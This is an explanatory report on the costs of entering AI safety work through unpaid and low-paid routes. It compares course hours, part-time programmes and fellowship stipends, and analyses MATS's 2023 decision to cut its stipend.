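# Financial barriers to entering AI safety through unpaid and low-paid routes

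## The route into AI safety work and the points where nobody pays

AI safety is the technical, governance and supporting work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The *International AI safety report 2026*, as summarised by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), covers malicious use such as cyberattacks, malfunctions such as misleading answers, and wider risks to things like the labour market. Many people in the field worry most about misalignment, where a capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

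Technical work is roughly divided into empirical and theoretical research. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models to measure what they can do, look inside them to find out why they behave as they do, or test ways of keeping them under control. Theoretical researchers work with mathematics and concepts, and have fewer jobs to apply for, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Governance work covers law, standards, treaties and policy. Supporting work includes recruitment, events and operations. Kairos, which runs training programmes for newcomers, argued in 2026 that the field had become shorter of generalists who do this work than of researchers.

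Four kinds of employer hire for this work. Nonprofits include METR, which tests whether leading AI systems could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may be unsafe. Universities such as Cambridge, MIT and Berkeley host research groups. Governments have set up institutes, the best known of which is the UK AI Security Institute. The fourth kind is the frontier labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), which train the most capable models. Most of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Pay differs a lot between the four kinds of employer and is probably lowest in academia.

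Getting hired by any of them is hard for a beginner. 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to a shortage of managers, which limits how many juniors an organisation can supervise. Courses, bootcamps and fellowships have therefore grown up to bridge the gap between a person's education or previous career and their first job in the field. Participants cover many of the costs themselves, and the amount varies by stage. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide to these programs, estimates that the whole transition takes several months in the optimistic case and a year or more in the median one. That is one practitioner's estimate with no survey behind it, but it suggests that people may have to go a long time without a salary.

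### The stages in order

The usual start is a free online course. BlueDot Impact, a British training organisation, runs two of the most common. *AGI Strategy* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) takes 25 hours, and *Technical AI Safety* takes 30. Participants can finish either course in about a week or spread it over five or six weeks. They aren't paid, but they don't need to leave a job to take part.

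Self-study is normally unpaid. People in the field call it upskilling, meaning a period of study and practice projects intended to make someone employable in AI safety. For a technical researcher, it covers programming, the mathematics behind neural networks, and enough hands-on practice to train and analyze a small language model. 80,000 Hours reports a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably want to interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Spending 300 hours on this, for example, would take seven or eight weeks of full-time work, or thirty weeks at ten hours a week on top of a job, not counting the learning that comes before it.

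Some people do part of their study in a bootcamp that covers some of their expenses. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, planned its eighth round for about 30 people in London, from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It offered no stipend (a fixed living payment for a programme or grant period, usually without the benefits or job security of a salary), but it did offer to cover travel, housing and food. This is in-kind support, which means housing, meals, travel, office space or computing that a programme pays for in place of cash. ML4Good, which runs shorter and more introductory camps, provides teaching, accommodation and meals, but most participants pay for their own travel. ARENA participants have almost no expenses in London, but they still owe rent at home while earning nothing for up to five weeks.

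Next the entrant needs work to show, such as a write-up of an experiment, a dataset, a benchmark (a standard test for models) or a replication of somebody else's result, posted where a selector can read it. The *Roadmap* lists some short formats that force a person to finish, among them a three-day online hackathon and a 30-hour project sprint. This stage is also normally unpaid, but grants from BlueDot Impact have become a fairly common exception. Its *Rapid Grants* pay up to $20,000 for study or a project, including living costs, and BlueDot had made 1,359 of them by its latest count. The average grant is only a little over $3,000, though, and that includes grants for meetups, conference travel and computing. For most recipients, the money is closer to a month's living costs than to a replacement for a wage.

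The next step is a part-time mentored project. The largest programme is SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for three months of remote work at 5 to 20 hours a week, or roughly 65 to 250 hours in total. In governance, Arcadia Impact advertised a 2026 taskforce as an "unpaid research fellowship" at eight hours a week for twelve weeks. AI Safety Camp, another online programme of about three months, had no funds for stipends when it called for project leaders for its 2026 round, and said that any late money would go only to participants living in low-income countries. These projects are normally unpaid, but a person with a full-time job and free evenings can take part without resigning.

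The *Roadmap* tells readers to expect to do several such projects in a row before they have a strong result, and places are getting harder to win. In autumn 2025, someone who applied to three to five SPAR projects had about a 20% chance of a place. A year later Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications in one round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to offer well over 500 places. If each application came from a different person, roughly one in ten applicants would get a place. A strong candidate's chances probably fell by less, since Kairos also says that more of the applications are now weak.

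Normal pay begins with the full-time fellowship, a fixed-term programme, usually two to four months long, that gives a newcomer a mentor, a project and often money. The part-time programmes are often called fellowships too, so an applicant can't judge the pay from the name. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, offers a twelve-week fellowship in Berkeley or London for winter 2027 with a stipend of $6,400 a month. It also covers housing, meals and travel, so a fellow without dependants has few money worries during those twelve weeks.

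Very few people get that far. The *Roadmap* gives an acceptance rate of about 5% for MATS in summer 2026, and counts 32 places for more than 2,000 applications to Anthropic's fellowship in autumn 2025. It also says, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person who wins a place on a fellowship of this kind already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or the equivalent. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. This may be consistent with the anecdotal evidence, since many people who are eligible to apply may be unlikely to win a place. If that evidence is roughly right, the typical fellow did the work that won them a place before any fellowship paid them, either unpaid in the evenings or on savings, or in a PhD programme or earlier research job that happened to fund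 something similar.

After the fellowship, the next step is either a paid extension or a personal grant. MATS says that over 80% of its fellows receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Everyone else who wants to carry on has to find an employer or a grant-maker. The main sources of grants are *Career development and transition funding* from Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, which start at about $20,000. People who live on such a grant and work without an employer are called independent researchers. BlueDot Impact wants to see concrete recent action before it pays, and it doesn't allow grantees to hold even a part-time job alongside. So its grants, like fellowship places, tend to go to applicants who already have work to show. By its latest count, BlueDot Impact had made 84 Career Transition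 Grants, while thousands of people apply to SPAR.

The last stage is a salaried job. Applying and waiting between any two of these stages may also take weeks or months, and this time is normally unpaid.

### People who skip stages

Many people skip most of these steps. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some empirical research jobs right away, even without a machine learning background. It reports that one hiring manager at Anthropic said they would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library. The *Roadmap* advises machine learning researchers who already have several publications to apply only to the most selective fellowships or go directly for jobs. People on this path may move from one salary to another with no unpaid month in between, or go straight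 from a degree into a paid post.

Others enter through a PhD, which takes four to six years. 80,000 Hours treats a PhD as practically the default for people who want to lead research. The MATS Residency, for experienced academics and industry researchers, opened for applications in August 2026. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. One of its tracks is for people with a research record in a neighbouring field who need time to build one in AI safety.

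Real careers vary from this route. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took BlueDot's free introductory course. A grant from Coefficient Giving let her resign, study over a summer and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at a Berkeley research centre and joined the UK AI Security Institute. She did a degree and an internship instead of the part-time project and the fellowship.

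The route into governance and supporting roles is less clearly defined. Coefficient Giving's examples of what it might fund include a law degree, a master's in public policy and an unpaid internship at a think tank. The internship example shows that unpaid work before a first job is not unique to AI safety. Kairos and others have only recently begun building programmes for generalists.

### Three ways money can stop someone

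People use "can't afford it" for three different problems, which two terms help tell apart. Runway is the number of months a person can cover their expenses without new income, so someone with $12,000 in the bank who spends $2,000 a month has six months. Opportunity cost is the income and advancement a person gives up by leaving or not taking another job. An engineer who earns $10,000 a month and takes the MATS stipend gives up $3,600 a month before tax, minus whatever the free housing and meals are worth to them, plus any promotion they miss by being away. A well-paid engineer can easily have both a long runway and a high opportunity cost.

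The most obvious problem is a lack of money to live on during an unpaid stage. A recent graduate with three weeks' rent saved can't spend five weeks at ARENA, even with free accommodation, if they still have to pay rent at home. In principle, a fairly small sum at the right moment would be enough.

Other people have the cash but can't risk failure. A nurse with a year's savings and two children could pay for six months of study, but if no fellowship or job followed, the family would have nothing left for an emergency. Someone in that position has to consider the odds as well as the cost, and at acceptance rates of 5% the odds are poor. Kairos describes a growing number of people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to study full time, and calls these "highly risky lateral moves". The people who make them are, almost by definition, those who could absorb the loss or who misjudged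 the risk. Those who considered the same odds and stayed where they were don't appear in a training programme's records.

The remaining problem is the salary at the end of the route. A machine learning engineer with ample savings and an easy way back into industry may still turn down a university post because the salary won't cover the mortgage and a parent's care. Funding for the transition doesn't help this person, who would need a higher salary or a job with a different kind of employer.

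One person can face all three costs, but they don't always prevent entry. Bryce Cai, another of Coefficient Giving's grantees, used a grant to move from a computational biology start-up into AI safety through an internship that became a job. He estimates that without the money the move would have taken several months longer. A funder's own success stories are a skewed sample, but his case suggests that money sometimes affects how soon people enter the field rather than whether they do. Any count of the people these costs keep out would have to separate those who gave up from those who arrived late.

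## Unpaid study and project work before a first paid place

Funders and employers in AI safety want evidence of ability before they pay anyone. Producing that evidence usually takes months, and those months are unpaid unless someone already trusts the applicant. A newcomer without savings can get stuck because they have no way to support themselves while they do this work.

The same demand comes up even when the place is unpaid. In SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the organisers suggest that technical applicants complete the ARENA curriculum and do independent research, such as replicating a paper. They want strong writing samples from policy applicants. SPAR also says that it requires no research experience and that many of its mentees have none. These statements are compatible because each mentor picks their own mentees and competition varies widely between projects. In autumn 2025 the most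 popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Applying widely seems to help. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of a place, compared with 33% for those who applied to six to ten. The second group may also have been keener or better qualified, so the extra applications probably explain only part of the gap.

Funders can reasonably ask applicants for evidence of research ability. Their money is limited, they don't know most applicants, and a finished replication probably predicts that ability better than a statement of enthusiasm does. PhD students and machine learning engineers can produce such evidence during paid hours, so the requirement is mainly a barrier for people whose jobs leave them with nothing relevant to show.

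In May 2023, a programmer with a full-time remote job described the difficulty of getting into AI safety on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. They had a computer science degree and some commercial experience, but thought their best skills, such as learning quickly and coming up with ideas, wouldn't show on a CV. They hesitated to publish their ideas for fear of helping someone build more powerful AI. They were tired after work and slept irregularly, and taking their ADHD medication late enough to study in the evening made their sleep worse. They regretted having already spent a long time trying to become rich enough to fund themselves.

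A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, replied that the fund was often keen to pay people about 70% of their industry salary for six months to try alignment research. This was an option at least for applicants the fund believed in. But another reader, who was married with two children, replied that grants of 6 to 12 months were far too insecure for someone supporting a family. These are individual accounts from a few years ago, so they can't show how common either problem is. They do suggest that the programmer might have gladly accepted a six-month grant that the parent would have turned down.

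### How many months the study takes

ARENA's curriculum is the best documented and is free to study online. A graduate of the in-person course reports in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* that participants spend six to seven hours a day programming in pairs. Five weeks at that pace comes to 150 to 175 hours. ARENA's organisers set a higher target of at least 240 hours per participant for an early edition.

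Studying alone takes longer because a solo learner has no partner to suggest the next step and no teaching assistant to ask. The graduate also doubts that everyone can concentrate for six or seven hours a day without somebody to take turns with. The guide therefore advises most solo learners to skip parts of the material. It also offers a simple test, which is to time yourself on the exercises about image-recognition networks and then on those about transformers (the design behind current language models). In *ARENA learning experience*, one self-learner who skipped a lot logged 42.7 hours.

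The table converts these figures into calendar time. The last row allows 300 hours for Google DeepMind's test of reproducing a typical paper.

| Study | Hours | At 40 hours a week | At 10 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's two introductory courses | 55 | 1.5 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Selected parts of ARENA, alone | 43 | 1 week | 1 month |
| All of ARENA, at classroom pace | 150–175 | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 4 months |
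| ARENA at its early target | 240 | 6 weeks | 5.5 months |
| Practice at reproducing papers | 300 | 7.5 weeks | 7 months |

Someone who takes both introductory courses and counts ARENA towards the 300 hours of replication needs about 355 hours, which is two months of full-time study or eight months at ten hours a week. If they do the 300 hours of replication in addition to ARENA's 240, the total rises to 595 hours, which is three and a half months full-time or nearly fourteen at ten hours a week. A three-month mentored project afterwards brings the part-time total to between 11 and 17 months.

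These estimates are rough, and they assume a person who already programs well in Python and knows some university mathematics, as ARENA expects of its applicants. A beginner would need longer. AI coding tools can save time. A commenter on the solo guide recommended having a language model write the plotting code, and the tools have improved a lot since then. But they have improved for every applicant, so standing out may take as much work as before.

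A commenter in the same discussion made a good argument against finishing the curriculum. At one day of material a week, the course takes about half a year and delays the projects, which are "what will actually unlock further AI safety opportunities". This is probably right for a part-time learner, since fifty hours of study followed by a small published experiment gives a selector more to read than 200 hours of completed exercises.

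### What those months cost

Lost pay is the largest cost for anyone who cuts their hours. An employee on $5,000 a month who moves to a four-day week gives up $1,000 a month before tax and gains about eight hours a week, so 355 hours of study takes ten months and costs around $10,000. Resigning to study full-time for two months would cost the same in wages, but the employee would also lose the job and any health insurance or pension that came with it. Many people study in the evenings because they lose no wages that way.

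Fees are a much smaller barrier than unpaid time. One person who worked through ARENA and then a small project of their own on Google Colab, which rents out computing by the hour, bought only $10 of credits. Original experiments cost more because they often need longer training runs or thousands of paid queries to a commercial model. In BlueDot Impact's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, the typical grant for such costs was a few hundred dollars. Small grants can therefore cover the computing for a first project, but they don't make up for the unpaid hours unless they also pay living costs.

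In a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, an editor trying to enter AI safety in mid-career argued that portfolio work on top of a paid job squeezes out rest, health and relationships. The editor, who had moved to the United States after fifteen years in Russian-language media, also argued that anyone who can study, volunteer and apply for six months without meaningful income "is receiving a subsidy" from savings, family, a partner's earnings or unusually light obligations.

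The editor presents this as one person's experience and not a survey. The point about subsidy still holds, since somebody must pay the rent during six months without income, but one essay can't settle whether the field loses good people as a result. The editor also anticipated funders' objection that they can't spend scarce money on unproven people, and proposed small paid tasks with a definite output, so that the funder buys a piece of work and also sees the person's ability. This would let people prove themselves without asking anyone to trust a stranger with a six-month grant.

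### Which part-time programmes pay

Most part-time mentored programmes pay participants nothing, although several cover research or travel costs.

| Programme | Commitment | Pay for participants in 2026 | Costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for 3 months, remote | None | Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses |
| AI Safety Camp | 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, remote | None for most; small stipends possible in low-income countries | Some team expenses |
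| MARS | Part-time, July to September, with one week in Cambridge | None | Flights, lodging, meals and visa for the week; computing where needed |
| TARA | 14 Saturdays in the participant's own city | None | Computing, Saturday lunch, study space |

An earlier version of SPAR's website told applicants to assume that mentees would receive no compensation. The spring 2026 programme offered mentorship, a likely co-authored paper and a chance at demo-day prizes, which had totalled $7,000 the year before, but no stipend. A lack of money may not fully explain this. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and plans more staff, research managers and freer spending on computing for SPAR, but it has announced no payments to mentees. Paying 500 mentees $1,000 each would cost $500,000 a round.

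That $1,000 is what AI Safety Camp chose to pay team members when it had the money. In a fundraiser for its 11th edition, the organisers set stipends at $1,500 for a project lead and $1,000 for a team member, and offered them only to people who said the money would help. Project leads had priority, followed by members in low-income countries and then everyone else. In the tenth edition, the third group received no stipends. The organisers had hoped to raise $300,000 to pay everyone in the 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026, but they had no stipend money when they recruited its project leads. They later earmarked matched donations partly for stipends in low-income countries and for team reimbursements. The budget for the 12th edition includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

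Even the full stipend came to only about $7 an hour for a member who worked the expected ten hours a week for fourteen weeks. The organisers argued that it helped members stay committed and spared young researchers from taking side jobs. Chris Leong, who led a project, wrote that the stipend had lowered his stress about money and let him concentrate on the work. Tristan Williams, another former lead, thought it was reasonable to doubt whether stipends made sense, and would have paid the organisers first.

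Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS) flies participants to Britain for a week of joint work in Cambridge, and then they continue remotely. The organiser, Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026), says the programme "isn't paid". The Hub described the 2025 round as volunteer-based, with a commitment of roughly 8 to 15 hours a week or more. A participant with a job would probably also need a week's leave to attend the Cambridge week.

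### Whether unpaid part-time work is the cheapest way in

For people with a steady job and free weekends, these programmes are probably the cheapest way to find out whether they are good at research. Participants don't have to resign, move house or pay two rents, and if they dislike the work, they can stop after three months and still have their salary. Unpaid places are also cheap to run, so a programme can offer more of them.

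TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, gives the clearest evidence for this view. It teaches parts of the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays to people who can't leave their work, studies or families for months. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, and about 45% of its members were full-time professionals. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, 19 of the 21 participants finished, and they put their chances of completing the curriculum alone at 41.8% on average. They studied for about three and a half hours a week besides the full Saturdays. Each paid a bond of A$150, and finishers got A$165 back. The programme cost about A$900 per participant, not counting organisers who volunteered or were paid from other grants.

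TARA (2026) traced 15 of the 21 people in its cohort and found that nine had won a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That is 43% of the cohort even if none of the other six did. There was no comparison group, and the organisers had picked the 21 from 46 applicants, so some would surely have found such positions without the programme. Kairos similarly found around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes, but it doesn't say how many would have done so anyway.

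The defence is weaker for people whose free time is already taken up. An office worker who lives alone can give up fourteen Saturdays at little expense. A nurse on weekend shifts would have to swap shifts or give up paid work, and a single parent would have to find childcare, which a free course doesn't cover. Even a stipend of $7 an hour could be enough to let either of them take part.

Kairos now estimates that its most promising participants start to have an impact within five to nine months, and it links this partly to the risky moves some of them make into full-time study. Someone who studies for ten hours a week can't keep that pace. Mentors may also prefer a student who can offer 20 hours a week to an equally able employee who can offer six, although SPAR publishes no figures on this.

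SPAR and TARA help people collect evidence of their ability while keeping a paid job, but the next step is usually full-time, often a twelve-week fellowship or a short grant, and most people would have to leave their job to take it. The parent who found 6 to 12 month grants too insecure could spend fourteen Saturdays at TARA, finish a good project and still have to choose between a secure job and short-term funding.

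## What fellowships pay and how stipends are set

For the two to five months of a full-time fellowship, the stipend and any free housing have to cover a fellow's bills. Someone without savings has little other money to make up a shortfall.

Besides MATS, several programmes train technical researchers. Anthropic runs a fellowship in the United States, Britain and Canada, and Constellation runs the *Astra Fellowship* at its research centre in Berkeley. LASR Labs, in London, puts participants into teams of three or four to write a paper. It belongs to Arcadia Impact, which also advertised the unpaid governance taskforce. ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London take both technical and governance researchers. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) advertised a nine-week summer round.

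Two think tanks run fellowships for policy work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* in London and its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* in Washington. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) offers its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* in London, in Washington or remotely.

### Current rates

Programmes quote pay weekly, monthly or as a lump sum. The table converts each figure to a weekly pre-tax rate.

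| Programme | Length | Cash | Per week | In-kind support and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027, Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $1,600 | Housing, travel, office, weekday lunch and dinner |
| Anthropic, cohorts starting May and July 2026 | 4 months | Paid weekly | $3,850, £2,310 or C$4,300 | Shared workspace, benefits that vary by country |
| Constellation (Astra), Berkeley | 5 months | $42,000 | About $1,940 | Workspace, shared daily meals |
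| GovAI, Washington, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $21,000 | $1,750 | Travel, desk, weekday lunch |
| IAPS, spring 2027 | 12 weeks | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | $1,500 or $2,000; $250 more in Washington or London | Healthcare benefits, travel and lodging for a two-week opening event |
| LASR Labs, London, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £1,154 | Food, office, flights |
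| GovAI, London, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | £12,000 | £1,000 | Travel, desk, weekday lunch |
| ERA, Cambridge, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | £1,000 | Lodging, travel, meals in working hours |
| Häberli and colleagues (Pivotal), London, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | £667 or £889 | £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London, travel, weekday meals |

MATS advertises $6,400 a month, but its *Frequently asked questions* lists $1,600 a week, so the advertised month is four weeks long. Over a calendar month the stipend comes to about $6,930, and the engineer who leaves a $10,000-a-month salary gives up about $3,100 a month rather than $3,600. Constellation may also count a month as four weeks, in which case Astra pays $2,100 a week rather than $1,940.

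Anthropic pays far more than the others. Its American rate is about $96 an hour, or roughly $67,000 over four months. The British and Canadian rates are worth less. The British rate of £2,310 a week would match the American $3,850 only if a pound were worth $1.67, and it has been worth far less for years. Unlike a training charity, Anthropic can hire its fellows. It says over 35% of past fellows later joined full-time, so the stipend probably works partly as a recruitment cost and has to attract people who could earn a technology salary elsewhere.

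OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027, with a monthly stipend, but left the amount to the application form. At the low end, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 for five months of part-time work, or about $230 a week. That can supplement a salary but not replace one.

MATS describes its stipends as private grants and warns that fellows may owe tax on them where they live. Most of these programmes don't provide the benefits of an ordinary job, although IAPS and Anthropic offer some. In exceptional cases, MATS lets fellows drop to 20 hours a week for half the stipend.

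### What the stipends cover in London, Cambridge and Berkeley

The Living Wage Foundation, which calculates how much people in Britain need to earn to live on, set its London rate at £14.80 an hour in October 2025, or £592 for a 40-hour week. Pivotal's ordinary stipend is about 13% above this, GovAI's is 69% above it, LASR's is nearly double it, and Anthropic's London stipend is almost four times as much. ERA provides lodging and pays £1,000 a week, which is 86% above a 40-hour week at the foundation's rate for the rest of Britain, £13.45 an hour.

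Rent changes how the fellowships rank. If a room in a shared London flat costs £1,000 a month, or about £230 a week, a GovAI fellow would have around £770 a week left before tax, and a LASR fellow around £920 with food already covered. Pivotal's £2,000 towards housing would cover almost exactly nine weeks in the same room, so a fellow from outside London would keep nearly all of the weekly £667. A Pivotal fellow who already lives in London gets no housing money and would have about £435 left, which is enough for one careful person but probably not for anyone supporting a child.

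After housing costs, MATS and Astra are much closer than their stipends suggest. If a room in Berkeley costs $1,500 a month, an Astra fellow has about $1,590 a week left after rent, almost exactly what a MATS fellow gets with housing included. If the Astra fellow rents a one-bedroom flat for $2,500 a month, about $1,360 a week is left. All of these amounts are well above the $767 earned in a 40-hour week at Berkeley's July 2025 minimum wage of $19.18 an hour. Anthropic's American fellows would have about $3,500 a week left after paying for the $1,500 room.

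GovAI and IAPS both pay fellows in Washington $21,000, or $1,750 a week. IAPS pays this as $18,000 plus a $3,000 supplement. A fellow paying $1,500 a month for a room would have about $1,400 a week left, more than most of the British fellows have.

Free housing is worth the full market rent only to someone who would otherwise have to pay it. It does little for a fellow who already lives in the area or can't give up a lease at home, and it helps a single graduate moving out of a student room the most. The cash column is therefore a better guide for parents and people with mortgages, while the in-kind column matters more to newcomers with few commitments.

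The *Undergraduate Summer Programme* at Britain's Medical Research Council paid students £457.56 a week tax-free in 2026, which is exactly 36 hours at £12.71, the legal minimum hourly wage for adults. It pays at the end, so a student without savings would have to borrow to get through the summer. AI safety fellowships pay well by comparison, but they recruit people who are often past their first degree and have better-paid alternatives, so an undergraduate placement is a low standard to judge them by.

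### Rising rates during 2026

MATS offered $15,000 for twelve weeks in summer 2026 and $5,000 a month for ten weeks in the autumn. Both come to $1,250 a week, since MATS counts a month as four weeks. The winter 2027 rate is $1,600 a week, which is 28% higher.

| MATS programme | Length | Stipend per week | Per hour at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $1,600 | $40 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $1,200 | $30 |
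| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | $31.25 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $1,250 | $31.25 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 | $40 |

MATS has returned to the $40 an hour it paid in 2023, although inflation has since reduced the value of that rate. It seems to have paid less for some time in between, as an older, undated version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* offered $14,400 for twelve weeks, or $30 an hour.

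The increase also narrowed the gap between MATS's initial stipend and its extension stipend. Fellows who win a 6 to 12 month extension get $7,680 a month, the same amount in both the autumn and winter calls. Moving to the extension would raise an autumn fellow's pay by 54% and a winter fellow's by 20%.

Other programmes raised their pay too. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) advertised £11,000 for the summer programme, and the stipend for the winter programme, also thirteen weeks long, is 36% higher at £15,000. *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)* offered a £34,125 annual salary, pro rata, or about £656 a week, plus accommodation. A year later, ERA moved to £1,000 a week. Pivotal raised its stipend from £5,000 in *Applications Open*, its call for summer 2025, to £6,000 a year later. IAPS advertised $15,000 to $22,000 for summer 2026 and now offers $18,000 to $24,000.

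These programmes compete for many of the same applicants, which probably explains some of the increase. Better funding may explain some of it too. Newcomers who decided they couldn't afford a fellowship at early 2026 rates have reason to reconsider.

### How MATS cut its stipend in 2023

MATS's summer 2023 programme lasted eight weeks and had a stipend of $40 an hour. A separate organisation, AI Safety Support, paid the stipend through grants to the scholars (MATS's name for its fellows at the time), while MATS covered housing, offices, travel and computing.

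Afterwards, MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part. The average was $2,160 a month ($13.50 an hour), including the 35% of respondents who said they would have taken part without a stipend. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month ($21.79 an hour). The two averages are slightly inconsistent, since $2,160 spread over the remaining 65% would give about $3,320, but the difference is too small to affect the overall finding.

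MATS and AI Safety Support cut their stipend to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, for winter 2023–24. They said they chose this rate because it would have satisfied 85% of the alumni surveyed, was more than twice the average minimum, and was still higher than comparable academic mentorship programmes paid. MATS also said that the cut funded about 18 more places. Constellation then adopted the same rate for its winter programmes.

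The 85% figure is the most useful of these. The average is much less useful because people decide whether to come by comparing the stipend with their own minimum. A programme that paid exactly $2,160 would have kept the people willing to come unpaid but lost a large share of the rest.

MATS asked some of the alumni who had given low numbers to explain why. They cited savings, other funding, jobs they could return to, the free housing, food and office, and an expectation that moving into AI safety would mean low pay. Most of these reasons reflect people's circumstances, not how much they value the work. Someone with a year's savings can truthfully answer zero because they would pay the rent themselves. Such answers lower the average, so a programme that sets its pay by the average is assuming, without checking, that its next applicants will also have savings.

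One alumnus who would have come unpaid still valued the stipend as a sign that MATS was "a serious programme that expects to get serious people". Asking for the lowest stipend this person would accept would miss that benefit. Whether higher pay also attracts people for the wrong reasons is a separate question.

### The people MATS could not survey

MATS acknowledged two weaknesses. Alumni answered knowing how much they had gained, whereas applicants have to decide before they know. The answers also suffered from survivorship bias, because they came only from people who had taken part. They left out anyone who had stayed away because $40 an hour was too little.

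A survey of people who accepted a fellowship leaves out those who couldn't accept the pay. Suppose that, of ten equally able people, three would come unpaid and the others need at least $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $5,500, $7,000, $8,000 and $9,000 a month. At $40 an hour, or $6,400 for a four-week month, the first seven come. Their average minimum is $2,071, or $3,625 without the three who would come unpaid. A rate of $4,800 would satisfy six of those seven (86%), but only six of the original ten.

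These results are very close to what MATS found. But $4,800 is enough for only six of the original ten, and the average minimum for the whole group is $3,850. If thirty people had needed more than $6,400 instead of three, the seven alumni would have given the same answers. We therefore can't tell from MATS's survey whether the stipend shut out almost nobody or most of the good candidates.

MATS could reasonably use its alumni survey to judge a stipend cut but not a rise. The people who would come at $40 an hour but not at $30 were mostly among the alumni already, so MATS could estimate how many participants a cut would lose. About 15% said that $4,800 was too low, though hindsight probably makes that an underestimate. MATS could not use the survey to judge whether $40 had been high enough, because the people a higher stipend would attract had never come.

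MATS answered its own objection by saying that the same caveats would apply at any stipend. They would, but a higher stipend excludes fewer people, so a survey taken at $60 an hour would miss fewer than one taken at $40. If MATS surveyed the winter cohort, the $30 rate would have excluded more of the people with high minimums, and the average minimum would probably be lower again. A programme that kept cutting its pay on this kind of evidence could end up paying far less than it did at the start.

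MATS had heard of one person who didn't apply because of the new rate, and it expected that there would always be such cases. One case is little evidence of how many others there were, since people who rule out a fellowship because of the stipend rarely tell the program.

About 21% of the winter scholars said they might otherwise have been working at a technology company outside AI safety, while 24% would have done independent research without a mentor and 13% would have taken classes. Almost half were students. These answers suggest that most were not giving up a large salary. People with large salaries may have been uninterested, rejected or unable to afford the program, and a survey of admitted scholars can't separate these explanations. MATS said in the same review that it wanted to reach more experienced researchers and engineers, the group most likely to require a high stipend.

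### Stipend size against the number of places

The case for a lower stipend is that it pays for more people. If a programme has a budget B, pays each fellow a stipend s and spends k on each fellow's other costs, such as housing, food, travel, office space, staff and computing, the number of places n is

n = B / (s + k)

The winter 2023–24 programme lasted ten weeks, so the stipend came to $12,000 at $30 an hour and would have been $16,000 at $40. If the budget covers only stipends, the $756,000 that funded 63 scholars at $30 an hour would have funded about 47 at $40.

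MATS reported a difference of about 18 scholars. Training stipends may account for the gap between that figure and the estimate based on main-programme stipends alone. Before the main programme, 24 people received $4,800 each for a training phase run by the researcher Neel Nanda, which brings the total stipend bill to $871,200. At the old rate of $40 an hour, the trainees would have received $6,400 each, or $153,600 in total. The rest would have covered about 45 scholars, 18 fewer than the 63 MATS funded.

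MATS's figure therefore appears to count only stipends. This is fair if AI Safety Support's grants were funded separately and MATS had spare beds and desks. Otherwise, each extra scholar also needed housing, food and staff time, and the stipend cut paid for fewer places. The next table holds the winter programme at 63 scholars and uses illustrative values of k.

| Other cost per fellow (k) | Places at $30 an hour | Places at $40 an hour | Places gained by the cut |
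|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 53 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 63 | 56 | 7 |
| $40,000 | 63 | 58 | 5 |

On a fixed budget, raising the stipend reduces the number of places, but by less when the stipend is a smaller part of what each fellow costs. For a small rise, the percentage of places lost is roughly the percentage rise multiplied by the stipend's share of the total cost. A 10% rise loses about 5% of the places if the stipend is half of the cost, and about 2.5% if it is a quarter.

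Computing budgets for fellows have grown substantially since 2023. In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a computing budget of $12,000 for the whole programme. For winter 2027, it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, or up to $48,000 over twelve weeks, and half as much on other tracks. The stipend rose by $4,200 over the same period.

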